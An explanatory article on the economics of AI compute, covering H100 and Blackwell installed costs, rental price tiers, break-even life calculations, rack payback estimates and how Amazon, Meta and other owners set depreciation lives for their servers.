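# What GPU depreciation and rental prices reveal about the future of AI compute

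## What are GPU depreciation, rental prices and utilisation, and why do forecasters look at them?

GPU depreciation is the loss in value of graphics processing units (GPUs) over time. GPUs are the most common kind of chip for building and running AI systems. Companies buy them in very large numbers, spread the cost over several years in their accounts, and either use them or rent them out. The rental price is what a customer pays to use one GPU for one hour (a GPU-hour). Utilisation can mean the share of a provider's GPUs that customers have rented, or the share of a chip's computing capacity that goes into useful work. Forecasters of AI progress follow all three because computing power ("compute") is one of the main inputs to AI and much of the evidence is public.

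### The chips

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers rate a chip by how many FLOP it can do per second. They measure a training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data, by the total FLOP it takes. The largest runs use many thousands of chips for months.

NVIDIA's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, although Google and Amazon design their own (the TPU and Trainium). Five NVIDIA models appear repeatedly in price indexes and company filings.

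| Chip | Family | Introduced | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | Ampere | 2020 | 312 |
| H100 | Hopper | 2022 | 989 |
| H200 | Hopper | 2023 | 989 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 2024 | 2,250 |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 2,250 |

The years show when each chip was unveiled, which can be well before customers have it. NVIDIA (2020) said the A100 was already shipping when it announced the chip in May 2020, but TechRadar's *Nvidia GTC 2025* (2025) covered the launch of the B300 family months before the first products were due.

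The speeds come from NVIDIA's specifications, which often list double the figure that applies to ordinary training runs. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits. According to a datasheet footnote, this assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips numbers that a developer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, which is called the dense figure. Ordinary training runs don't use sparsity, so the dense figure is the right one for estimating their compute, and using the larger figure would overstate it by a factor of two.

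"16-bit" means that the chip stores each number using 16 zeros and ones. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, and developers have been moving towards fewer bits. The 16-bit speed is a common way to compare chip generations, but some models train at lower precision and get more computation from the same chip.

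It also misses some differences that customers pay for. The H200 is no faster than the H100 in the table, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, which helps when running large models. The B300 matches the B200 at 16 bits but is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits in NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers. The B300's speed also depends slightly on its packaging. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on such hardware, lists 2,500 trillion FLOP per second for the version in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, the GB300 NVL72. The next generation, Rubin, should reach 4,000 trillion, according to NVIDIA's preliminary figures.

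Analysts often add up fleets of mixed chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI bases this conversion on each chip's highest 8-bit speed, so its totals will differ slightly from a sum made from the table above.

### Who buys, who rents out and who rents

The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest clouds and data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In its published methodology, Epoch AI attributes around half of NVIDIA's flagship AI chip revenue in 2023–2025 to the same five companies. Google's and Amazon's own chips presumably account for part of the gap between the two shares. Epoch AI models all these figures from earnings commentary, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

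Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best documented because it is publicly traded and has to file accounts. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it had 43 data centers with more than 850 megawatts of active power at the end of 2025.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of roughly 1.3 to 2.2 million. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own huge fleets of chips, but the labs get only part of them, and the size of that share is one of the main uncertainties in the data.

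These roles overlap. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, built data centers for its own models and now also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A hyperscaler may also rent a cluster from a neocloud and pass it on to an AI lab for a share of the revenue. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes this arrangement as common. The neocloud can then borrow cheaply because its contract is with the hyperscaler, which has excellent credit. As a result, a developer's compute costs appear in its accounts mostly as a cloud bill, while the chips and their depreciation appear in another company's accounts, sometimes those of the cloud provider's own supplier.

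### Spot, on-demand and contract prices

An hour on an H100 has no single price because providers sell the same chip on very different terms. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, offers most of these terms. On-demand customers pay by the second without a commitment. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*, customers can also pay less by committing to one or three years, or reserve a cluster of GPUs as a "Capacity Block". Amazon sells spot capacity, which would otherwise go unused, for less than the on-demand price, but can take it back with only two minutes' warning, according to AWS's *Spot Instances*. Spot capacity therefore suits work that can stop and resume, such as batches of data analysis.

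Amazon also adjusts its spot price gradually as supply and demand change, but keeps its on-demand price static. SemiAnalysis found that smaller providers keep their on-demand prices fixed for a long time, changing them only when too many GPUs are unrented or none are left. On-demand prices can therefore stay flat while the share of GPUs rented rises from half to all. In the on-demand market, the number of GPUs still available is a better sign of demand than the price.

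Most of the money is in contracts for a fixed term. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, divides the market by length:

- Rentals under three months, including spot and on-demand, are in many cases leftover capacity, though a few providers specialise in them.
- Contracts from three months to about three years serve AI start-ups and smaller labs. The one-year contract reacts most sensitively to a shortage, because large buyers who need extra capacity spill over into it.
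- Deals of four or five years belong mainly to the big AI labs, which take clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts or more. Fifty megawatts is enough for about 24,000 GPUs in GB300 racks.

Neoclouds prefer the longest deals because lenders will accept them as security, and a loan that ends when the contract does leaves little exposure to later rental prices. CoreWeave, for example, gets most of its revenue from committed contracts, whose average length rose from four years to five during 2025, according to its letter to shareholders. The price a frontier developer pays therefore depends a good deal on when it signed. A price index for new one-year contracts may be a poor guide to the price of a five-year deal signed two years earlier.

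### Two kinds of depreciation

Accounting depreciation is the yearly expense that follows from the useful life a company chooses for an asset. If a company buys a machine for $60,000 and writes it down to zero in equal amounts over six years, it records an expense of $10,000 a year, and the machine's book value after one year is $50,000.

Economic depreciation is the actual fall in the machine's resale value or in what it can still earn. The owner loses $30,000 if the resale value halves in the first year, and nothing if it doesn't fall. The accounts show the same $10,000 of depreciation either way, unless the fall is large enough to force a special write-down.

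Both cases are plausible. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, fitted a trend to past data-center GPUs and found that the price per unit of 16-bit speed fell by about 30% a year. If old chips had to compete with new ones on that measure alone, the $60,000 machine would be worth about $42,000 after a year, and the accounts would overstate its value. But buyers cannot always get new chips. On CoreWeave's *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), management reported that its average A100 price rose during 2025, when the chip was five years old, and that its average H100 price in the fourth quarter was within 10% of where it began the year. These are rental prices, which are only a guide to resale value, and CoreWeave has an interest in showing that old chips keep their value. Still, the prices are hard to reconcile with a steady 30% annual fall.

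### Two kinds of utilisation

Occupancy is the share of a provider's available GPU-hours that customers have rented or reserved. Model FLOP utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed used for the arithmetic a model needs.

A data center can have full occupancy while its chips run at well under half their peak speed, because much of the time they are waiting for data from memory or from other chips. GPUs that a customer reserves but leaves idle also count as occupied. Occupancy matters most to the owner, who has to recover the cost of the hardware from the hours customers pay for. Developers look at model FLOP utilisation to work out how much training they will get for a given amount of money.

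### From money to FLOP

Forecasters look at these figures because they connect companies' spending, which is reported, with training compute, which companies increasingly keep secret. The price of a GPU-hour determines how many hours a budget buys. The number of FLOP each hour yields depends on the chip and on how well the developer uses it. An H100 does about 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in an hour at full dense speed, and about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> at an illustrative model FLOP utilisation of 40%. With a budget, a price and a utilisation rate, an outsider can roughly estimate how large a training run a company could afford.

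AI companies split their compute between R&D, which covers experiments and training runs, and inference, which runs finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, after R&D had the larger share in 2024. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and only a minority went to the final training runs of released models. If the same held in 2025, those final runs used less than about a quarter of the company's compute, and a forecast that assumed they used the whole fleet would overestimate their compute by a factor of four or more.

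The reliability of such an estimate depends on where its numbers come from. The most reliable are the figures for depreciation, debt and lease obligations in the audited financial statements of listed companies. But CoreWeave records the depreciation of its servers under "technology and infrastructure", so a reader who looks only at "cost of revenue" will miss it. That depreciation also rests on management's estimate of the servers' useful life, which an auditor can check for reasonableness but cannot observe. CoreWeave also acknowledges material weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting.

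Different parts of an annual report are held to different standards. In CoreWeave's, the letter to shareholders gives a backlog of $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, which is the company's own measure of future business. The filing in the same report gives $60.7 billion of "remaining performance obligations", which accounting rules define. Like the letter, remarks on earnings calls, such as those about A100 prices, are unaudited.

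Contract prices mostly come from surveys, because buyers and sellers negotiate them in private. Every month SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers what they are paying or charging for a one-year H100 contract, and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Its index rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm checks the answers against actual transactions, including some it arranges itself. This gives it unusually good access, but it also sells the fuller data to investors, and outsiders cannot inspect the individual replies. The index is probably the best public guide to what new contracts cost, but it is weaker evidence than a figure in audited accounts.

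Advertised prices are the easiest to find. The rental company Spheron listed the H100 at $2.65 an hour on demand and $2.20 on spot on November 17, 2026. A listing like this shows what one provider offered on one day, but not how many GPUs were available at that price or whether anyone was paying it. SemiAnalysis finds that posted prices often change only after contract prices do. The gap between posted prices and the actual market was especially wide in March 2026, when on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out and a new customer could rent almost nothing at the prices on providers' websites.

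## What does an hour of GPU time cost the owner?

Whether a rental price is high or low depends on what an hour of GPU time costs the owner. Most of that cost comes from buying the chip and everything around it. The owner has to recover the purchase price from the hours customers rent before the chip stops earning, and that income also has to cover interest in the meantime, power, and upkeep.

### The installed price

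A GPU needs a server, a network linking it to other GPUs, and a building with power and cooling before it can earn anything. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a computing cluster from used parts, list a bare second-hand H100 at $18,500 in March 2026. A working server costs far more per GPU, even without the building. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on cloud contracts, assumes $285,000 for an eight-GPU server plus 18% for networking and storage, which comes to about $42,000 per GPU. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) starts from the $400,000 list price of NVIDIA's own eight-GPU H100 system, or $50,000 per GPU. The H200 version costs about $450,000 ($56,000 per GPU), according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, and Cao and colleagues give $600,000 ($75,000 per GPU) for an eight-GPU B200 system.

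New AI data centers often use whole racks instead. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts its installed cost at $4.5 million, or $62,500 per GPU. The rack accounts for $3 million of that, and land, building, electrical systems and cooling for most of the rest. The broker Bernstein estimated $5.9 million, or $82,000 per GPU, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The two estimates differ more on the surrounding infrastructure ($1.5 and $2.5 million) than on the hardware ($3.0 and $3.4 million). The next generation will probably cost more. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a Foxconn estimate of $9.1 million for a Vera Rubin rack, excluding the building.

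For an H100, $50,000 per installed GPU is therefore a reasonable round figure for the arithmetic, though slightly low. The capital cost of a GB200 would be 1.25 to 1.65 times as high.

### Interest and loss of value

Suppose a company owns a GPU with an installed price *P* at the start of the year. It could sell the GPU and invest the money at an interest rate *r*, earning *rP*. If it keeps the GPU, it gives up that income, and by the end of the year the GPU has also lost a fraction *δ* of its value. The rent has to make up for both and pay the year's running costs, *M*:

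yearly rent = *P* × (*r* + *δ*) + *M*

Economists call the first part the user cost of capital. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) takes it from a 1967 paper by Hall and Jorgenson and multiplies it by a term for taxes and tax credits. Without that term, the user cost is a pre-tax rent. The interest rate should be the owner's cost of capital, the average return its lenders and shareholders require.

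For most machines, the depreciation rate *δ* mainly reflects wear. A GPU that works perfectly also loses value when a better one goes on sale, and *δ* must include that loss. Hall and Jorgenson's simple version assumes that buyers expect equipment prices to stay the same, but buyers of AI chips have little reason to expect that.

The rule gives the rent for one year. The GPU is worth less the following year, so the competitive rent is lower too. But many contracts fix one price for several years. For those it is easier to choose a life of *n* years and find the level payment that repays the whole price with interest, as on a mortgage:

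yearly capital cost = *P* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)

If the GPU is still worth *S* after *n* years, the owner can subtract *S* × *r* ÷ ((1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) from each year's payment. Dividing the yearly cost by the number of rented hours gives the cost per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so at 80% occupancy the owner sells 7,008 of them.

If a GPU costs $50,000 and has no residual value after six years, recovering that price at a 10% cost of capital takes equal payments of $11,480 a year. In the first year, $5,000 of this is interest and $6,480 repays principal. At 80% occupancy, the capital cost is $1.64 per rented hour. It rises to $2.25 if the GPU can be rented for only four years, and to $2.87 if it can be rented for only three.

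Many published estimates leave out interest, idle time or both. Spreading $50,000 evenly over every hour of three years gives $1.90 an hour, a third less than $2.87. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* uses a similar formula, but adds power and subtracts a residual value. Its estimate is $1.89 an hour, almost the same as the $1.87 asking price for an H100 on the marketplace Vast.ai. I wouldn't take this match as proof that rents had settled at cost, because an owner with the same chips, some idle hours and interest to pay would have been losing money.

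Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* estimates $2.88 per GPU-hour at 80% occupancy. It spreads the cost of a $5.68 million rack evenly over five years and adds $318,000 a year for data-center space. Including 10% annual interest on the rack would raise the estimate to about $3.60.

Giving everything the chip's life also creates an error in the other direction. It overstates the cost, because buildings and electrical equipment outlast chips. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center charges 24% of the price each year for servers and networking but only 13% for the facility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server capacity at $44 billion, of which $14 billion, or roughly a third, is for the facility and other non-IT costs. Applying the 13% charge to a third of the $50,000 lowers the four-year capital cost from $2.25 to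 $1.81 an hour.

### Power and upkeep

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of 7.3 kilowatts for an eight-GPU H100 server during training, or about 0.9 kilowatts per GPU. Epoch AI adds 14% for cooling and other overheads and assumes electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. These figures give a power cost of just under 9 cents per GPU-hour. Including the power used while GPUs sit idle raises this to 11 cents per rented hour, a slight overestimate because it assumes idle GPUs draw as much power as busy ones.

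Upkeep is harder to estimate. *Who Pays for Thinking?* assumes that yearly operations cost 3.5% of the purchase price. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses 3% for maintenance. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures for maintenance, networking and other running costs add up to about 2% of their rack's installed cost. At 3.5%, upkeep on the $50,000 GPU is $1,750 a year, or 25 cents per rented hour.

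Adding both to the capital cost brings the total to about $2.00 an hour over six years, $2.61 over four and $3.23 over three.

Power matters much more for how soon a data center can open than for what an hour of GPU time costs. Newkirk and colleagues model an off-grid solar and battery system in West Texas supplying electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times Epoch AI's figure. That price would add about 24 cents to the cost of each rented hour. But a 100,000-GPU site loses about $175 million worth of computing for every month it waits for a grid connection, based on the $2.40 per GPU-hour that they use as the market value of an H100.

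### Which input matters most

The table starts from the four-year total of $2.61 and changes one input at a time. The two electricity prices, for Houston and southeastern California, come from Newkirk and colleagues.

| Input | Starting value | Cheaper case | Dearer case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earning life | 4 years | 6 years: $2.00 | 3 years: $3.23 |
| Occupancy | 80% | 90%: $2.32 | 60%: $3.48 |
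| Cost of capital | 10% | 6%: $2.42 | 15%: $2.86 |
| Electricity per kWh | 8.34 cents | 5.5 cents: $2.57 | 18.5 cents: $2.74 |
| Value left at the end | None | 20% of price: $2.30 | – |

Apart from the purchase price, occupancy and earning life matter most. Wing considers occupancy more important, which is right if the life is between four and six years. If three years is a serious possibility, the two matter about equally. Other models show similar ranges. In *Who Pays for Thinking?*, the cost before electricity rises from $1.90 to $3.40 as utilisation falls from 90% to 50%. Epoch AI's gigawatt data center costs about $7 billion a year if the IT equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. At roughly 480,000 GPUs per gigawatt, that is $1.66 to $3.09 per GPU-hour, without allowing for idle time. Owners can track occupancy from month to month, but they don't know the earning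 life when they place the order.

A higher cost of capital would add little to the hourly cost in the table, but it can take most of the profit of a company that relies on borrowed money. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, calculate that raising a neocloud's borrowing cost from 5.6% to 10% cuts its pre-tax profit from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%.

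Resale value makes less difference, because the owner doesn't receive the money until the hardware is sold. Cao and colleagues found A100 cards selling for about 16% of their launch price in March 2026, nearly six years after release. If the whole $50,000 installation kept that share of its value, the hourly cost over six years would fall by only about 15 cents.

### Running the formula backwards

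Nobody knows in advance how long a GPU will stay in use, but rents are at least partly visible. So it is often more useful to start with the rent and work out how long the GPU would need to earn it to cover the owner's costs.

H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to an index of neocloud transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At 80% occupancy, that brings in about $19,200 a year. After $2,510 in running costs, the owner has $16,690 left, or 33% of the $50,000 price. Subtracting 10% for interest leaves 23%, so the owner breaks even over the year if the GPU loses 23% of its value. In the fixed-life version, the owner breaks even after 3.7 years if the rent stays the same.

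| H100 rent per hour | Break-even life | Break-even loss of value in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.70 (one-year contracts, October 2025) | 8.0 years | 9% |
| $2.35 (one-year contracts, March 2026) | 4.7 years | 18% |
| $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | 3.7 years | 23% |
| $3.53 (advertised median, October 2026) | 2.7 years | 34% |

The first two rents come from SemiAnalysis' contract index and the last two from EconoTimes, so the rows are not one continuous series, but the change is still very large. At October 2025 rents, a buyer who paid $50,000 for an H100 would have needed eight years of steady rental income to break even. At rents five months later, the buyer would have needed less than five.

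The break-even life also depends heavily on the choice of rent. Using the advertised median instead of the transaction price shortens it by a year, and using hyperscalers' list prices shortens it much further. *AquiLLM* (2026) gives an on-demand price of $6.98 an hour for an H100 on Microsoft's cloud in September 2026. An owner who actually collected that price for 80% of the year would break even in about 14 months.

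The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the rent stays constant. If the $2.74 rent fell by 15% a year, the owner would break even after a little over six years instead of 3.7. If it fell by 20% a year, the owner would never recover the $50,000 with interest, because after about ten years the rent would no longer cover power and upkeep. The break-even life is therefore best read as a minimum, unless the owner has a contract that fixes the price.

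Someone deciding whether to buy an H100 today should calculate its hourly cost from what it would cost to buy and install one today. What an owner paid in 2023 affects whether that owner has made a profit, but not what the market rent should be now.

### What a gap between rent and cost means

If rents are well above the cost of new capacity, buying GPUs and renting them out earns more than the cost of capital, so companies have a reason to add GPUs until rents fall. Rents can take a long time to fall because chips, power and buildings are all slow to obtain, and a lasting gap between rents and cost is a sign of shortage.

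Rising rents alone are weaker evidence, because the cost of new capacity may be rising too. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 memory prices jumped, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some operators responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters, which tightened the rental market further. Part of the rise in rents that winter may therefore have reflected more expensive servers. A modest gap between rents and costs can also compensate owners for risk. SemiAnalysis puts the return on most long neocloud contracts in the teens, above the 10% in the worked example.

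Rents can fall far below full cost before owners switch anything off. The purchase money is already spent, so renting out the $50,000 GPU is worthwhile as long as it brings in more than the 36 cents an hour needed for power and upkeep. In a glut, owners would probably cut new orders first and keep renting out existing GPUs for whatever they could get. Those with loan payments due might accept very low offers. Rents for old chips can also fall without a glut. An H100 competes with newer chips that do more work per hour, so its rent should eventually fall below the level that would justify its original price.

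Market rents also matter to companies that use their own chips. Newkirk and colleagues point out that a company that gets less value from a GPU-hour than the market rent should rent it to someone else. When a developer trains a model in its own data centers, the real cost includes the rent it could have collected for the chips, even if it paid for them years ago.

### Does a rack pay for itself in a year?

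Carpinelli and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that an AI data center using GB200 racks earns back its cost in about one year. They took on-demand prices from three providers' websites in October 2025. Renting a rack cost $756 an hour at CoreWeave, $762 at Amazon and $1,152 at Oracle, or $10.50 to $16.00 per GPU. A rack rented out all year would bring in between $6.6 million and $10.1 million. They compared this revenue with the installed cost of $4.5 million and the $190,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and other running costs.

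On these figures alone, the payback time is even shorter, about eight months at CoreWeave's price. The economists round up to a year because they left out several things, including company overheads, idle time, failed GPUs and discounts on long contracts. They expect these omissions not to change the answer radically, but the discounts turn out to be large.

By July 2026, Nishball and colleagues were using rents of $6.75 an hour for a one-year contract on the newer GB300 and about $4.00 an hour when the price is fixed for six years. The table applies these rents to both estimates of the GB200 rack's installed cost. It keeps the Bank of Italy economists' running costs and, as they do, leaves out interest.

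| Rent per GPU-hour | Occupancy | Payback on a $4.5 million rack | Payback on a $5.9 million rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10.50, on demand | 100% | 0.7 years | 0.9 years |
| $10.50, on demand | 80% | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |
| $6.75, one-year contract | 80% | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |
| $4.00, six-year contract | 100% | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| $4.00, six-year contract | 80% | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |

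Payback still takes about a year at 80% occupancy, and roughly that at Bernstein's higher cost, but it takes longer at contract prices, which apply to most of the market. The 100% occupancy row is fairer for a six-year contract, because customers on these contracts usually pay whether or not they use the GPUs. With 10% interest, the $5.9 million rack in that row would take 3.1 years to pay for itself.

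Even that may be optimistic. Nishball and colleagues also calculate a neocloud's return if it has to fall back on a minimum rent guaranteed by NVIDIA, which averages $2.36 an hour over six years in their example. The return is about zero or slightly negative. Six years at that rent brings in $124,000 per GPU, so the equipment and six years of running costs must total roughly that much. Bernstein's rack cost plus the economists' running costs total only $98,000 per GPU. The higher figure presumably reflects more expensive GB300 servers and the cost of renting data-center space. At $4.00 an hour, a GPU would take about three and a half years to bring in $124,000.

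## How long do companies' accounts say the chips will last?

In the H100 example, a rented hour cost the owner $2.00 if the GPU earned money for six years and $3.23 if it did so for three. Nobody knows how long a chip will keep earning when it arrives, but the owner's accountants have to choose a useful life over which to spread the purchase price. Most of the biggest owners use five or six years. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argued that two or three years was more accurate and that five technology companies were overstating their profits.

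### How a company chooses a useful life

Under US and international accounting rules, an asset's useful life is the period over which the company expects to use it. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, points out that two owners of identical servers can therefore choose different lives if they plan to replace them at different times. Expected resale value also matters, because a company depreciates only the cost minus this residual value. A company that plans to sell a $60,000 server for $30,000 after three years records $10,000 of depreciation a year, the same as one that plans to run the server for six years and then scrap it.

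Management estimates how long the chips will last, and auditors can accept more than one estimate as reasonable. According to Parker's *The Useful Life Question*, the auditing standard AS 2501 requires auditors to gather evidence that the estimate is reasonable, including by examining the process, data and assumptions behind it.

National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that, under accounting rules, a change in useful life counts as a response to new information, not the correction of an error. The company applies the new life from then on, leaves its past accounts alone, and discloses the effect on current profit.

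When a company extends the life of machines it already owns, its profit gets an extra lift in the years just after the change. Suppose a company is two years into a four-year schedule for a $60,000 machine. The book value is $30,000, and the yearly charge is $15,000. If the company extends the life to six years, it spreads the remaining $30,000 over four years, and the charge falls to $7,500. That is less than the $10,000 it would have recorded with a six-year life from the start. Profit is then lower in years five and six than under the old schedule, which had no charges in those years.

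The assumed lifespan doesn't affect the company's cash. The company paid the $60,000 when it bought the machine, and its tax bill stays the same because US tax law has its own depreciation schedules. While a company is growing, it can spend far more cash on equipment than it records as depreciation. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) paid $116 billion for property and equipment but recorded only $38.5 billion of depreciation, amortization and similar charges. Most of the difference will reduce profits in later years. Some of it hasn't started to, because companies don't depreciate a data center until it enters service. In late 2025 the hyperscalers had more than $100 billion of assets still under construction, according to National Law Review.

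### When a company has to write chips down

If chips lose value faster than the schedule assumes, a company may have to record an impairment, a write-down outside the schedule. The US test is lenient. Rajgopal (2026) explains in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the company adds up the cash it expects from using and eventually disposing of the equipment, without discounting future cash. The company writes the equipment down to its fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay, only if this total is below book value.

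Suppose a GPU has a book value of $40,000 and should bring in $9,000 a year after running costs for another five years. US rules compare the book value with the undiscounted total of $45,000, so they require no write-down. At a 10% cost of capital, though, that income is worth only about $34,000 today. International rules discount the income, so they would require a write-down unless the owner could sell the GPU for at least $40,000. Companies also usually test groups of assets together, so strong income from new chips can make up for weak income from old ones. A lack of write-downs is therefore poor evidence that chips have kept their value.

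### Five or six years, mostly

The table gives the useful lives that the main owners have assumed since about 2020. The dates for Oracle and Microsoft, whose financial years start in June and July, are calendar dates.

| Company | Changes, in years | Latest life | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 3 to 4 (January 2020); 5 by 2023; 5 to 6 (January 2024); 6 to 5 for a subset (January 2025) | 5–6 years (end of 2025) | All servers and networking equipment |
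| Alphabet | 4 to 6 (2023) | 6 years (November 2025) | All servers, some network equipment |
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 (July 2022) | 2–6 years (June 2026) | All servers and network equipment |
| Meta | 4 to 5 in earlier steps; 5 to 5.5 (January 2025) | 5.5 years (end of 2025) | Most servers and network assets |
| Oracle | 4 to 5 (June 2022); 5 to 6 (June 2024) | 6 years (November 2025) | All servers and networking equipment |
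| CoreWeave | – | 6 years (November 2025) | Mainly AI servers |
| Nebius | – | 4 years (November 2025) | Mainly AI servers |

Some entries are more reliable than others. Those for Amazon and Microsoft match their latest annual reports. The figures for the two neoclouds come from SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and the latest figures for Alphabet and Oracle come from a comparison that the analyst Stephen Clapham published the same month. Secondary sources can be wrong. SiliconANGLE, for example, gave Amazon a six-year life ten months after Amazon had cut the life of some of its equipment to five years. SpaceX is not in the table because the figures for it are hearsay. A commenter in an online discussion of its prospectus, *SpaceX S-1*, put the life of its chips at 5.5 years and, a few lines later, at five.

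The five hyperscalers' figures cover servers in general, including the ordinary ones that host websites and databases, and the companies lengthened most of these figures before AI chips dominated their spending. Amazon moved from three years to four in 2020 after finding that it could keep renting out ordinary servers as progress in conventional chips slowed. SiliconANGLE notes that the industry had settled on six years before the big wave of AI investment. The neoclouds' figures are closer to a direct estimate for GPUs, and the two in the table differ by two years.

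The extensions added a lot to profits. Microsoft expected its move from four to six years to raise operating income by $3.7 billion in the first year, according to Parker. Alphabet's identical change increased its 2023 net income by $3.0 billion. Oracle's smaller extension in 2024 added $573 million.

### Amazon and Meta move in opposite directions

When Amazon extended the life of its servers from five years to six in January 2024, it credited improvements in its hardware, software and data-center designs. Its finance chief expected the change to add about $900 million to operating income in the first quarter. After a new study in late 2024, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers and networking equipment back to five years from January 1, 2025, because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI.

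Amazon expected the change to reduce 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion on equipment it already owned, but it then bought more of the same equipment during the year. According to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, the full effect in 2025 was $1.4 billion more depreciation and $1.0 billion less net income, or 10 cents a share. The extra depreciation grew during the year. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* lists $217 million in the first quarter and $392 million in the third, which leaves roughly $500 million for the fourth.

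Amazon also decided, mainly in the last quarter of 2024, to retire some equipment early, which meant charging its remaining book value over a shorter period. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) quotes Amazon's disclosure of about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in that quarter, with another $0.6 billion to come in 2025. These charges are stronger evidence than the new five-year life because they followed decisions to stop using equipment. But Amazon described the equipment only as certain servers and networking equipment. It may have been retiring ordinary servers to make room for AI, which would tell us little about how long GPUs last.

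Meta announced the opposite change in the same reporting season, extending the useful life of most of its servers and network assets to 5.5 years, also from January 2025. Susan Li, its finance chief, presented the extension as an efficiency gain, according to The Star's *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (2025). Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* reports that the change reduced Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share.

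Clapham found these numbers hard to reconcile. Amazon has far more equipment than Meta and changed the life by a full year, yet the effect was less than half as large. The main reason is probably that Amazon's change applied to only a "subset" of its equipment. Moving a server that is up to two years old from a six-year to a five-year schedule adds about 3.3–5.6% of its original cost to the next year's depreciation, so an effect of $0.7 billion implies that the change covered only about $13–21 billion of equipment. Amazon's equipment totaled $185 billion, although that includes trucks, aircraft and warehouse robots.

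Meta's $2.9 billion reduction in depreciation equals about a quarter of what it charged on its servers and network assets in 2024, even though moving from five years to 5.5 cuts the yearly charge on a new server by only 9%. Older equipment explains part of the gap, because a server with one year left on the old schedule has 18 months left on the new one, so its yearly charge falls by a third. Meta also bought many servers during 2024, and on the old schedule it would have had to record a full year's depreciation on them in 2025.

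Parker considers the split between Meta and Amazon the most important evidence in the debate. Both companies had seen the same news about AI hardware and done formal studies, and auditors accepted both results. Parker concludes that the profits moved because the estimate is flexible, not because the companies' economics differed. Cooper replies that different replacement plans can justify different useful lives. The two companies' plans could plausibly differ because Meta doesn't rent out computing power and can move old chips to its own work, whereas Amazon's customers can leave for a provider with newer chips.

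The disagreement was also smaller than it looked. Amazon lowered its estimate from six years and Meta raised its own from about five, leaving them within half a year of each other. The episode shows how much half a year can change profit, but it is weak evidence that the two companies expect their chips to last for very different lengths of time.

Companies still rarely shorten the useful life they assign to their servers. Hudson Labs found seven companies that had recently disclosed a new life for servers or similar equipment, including smaller ones such as Fastly and DigitalOcean, and only Amazon had shortened it.

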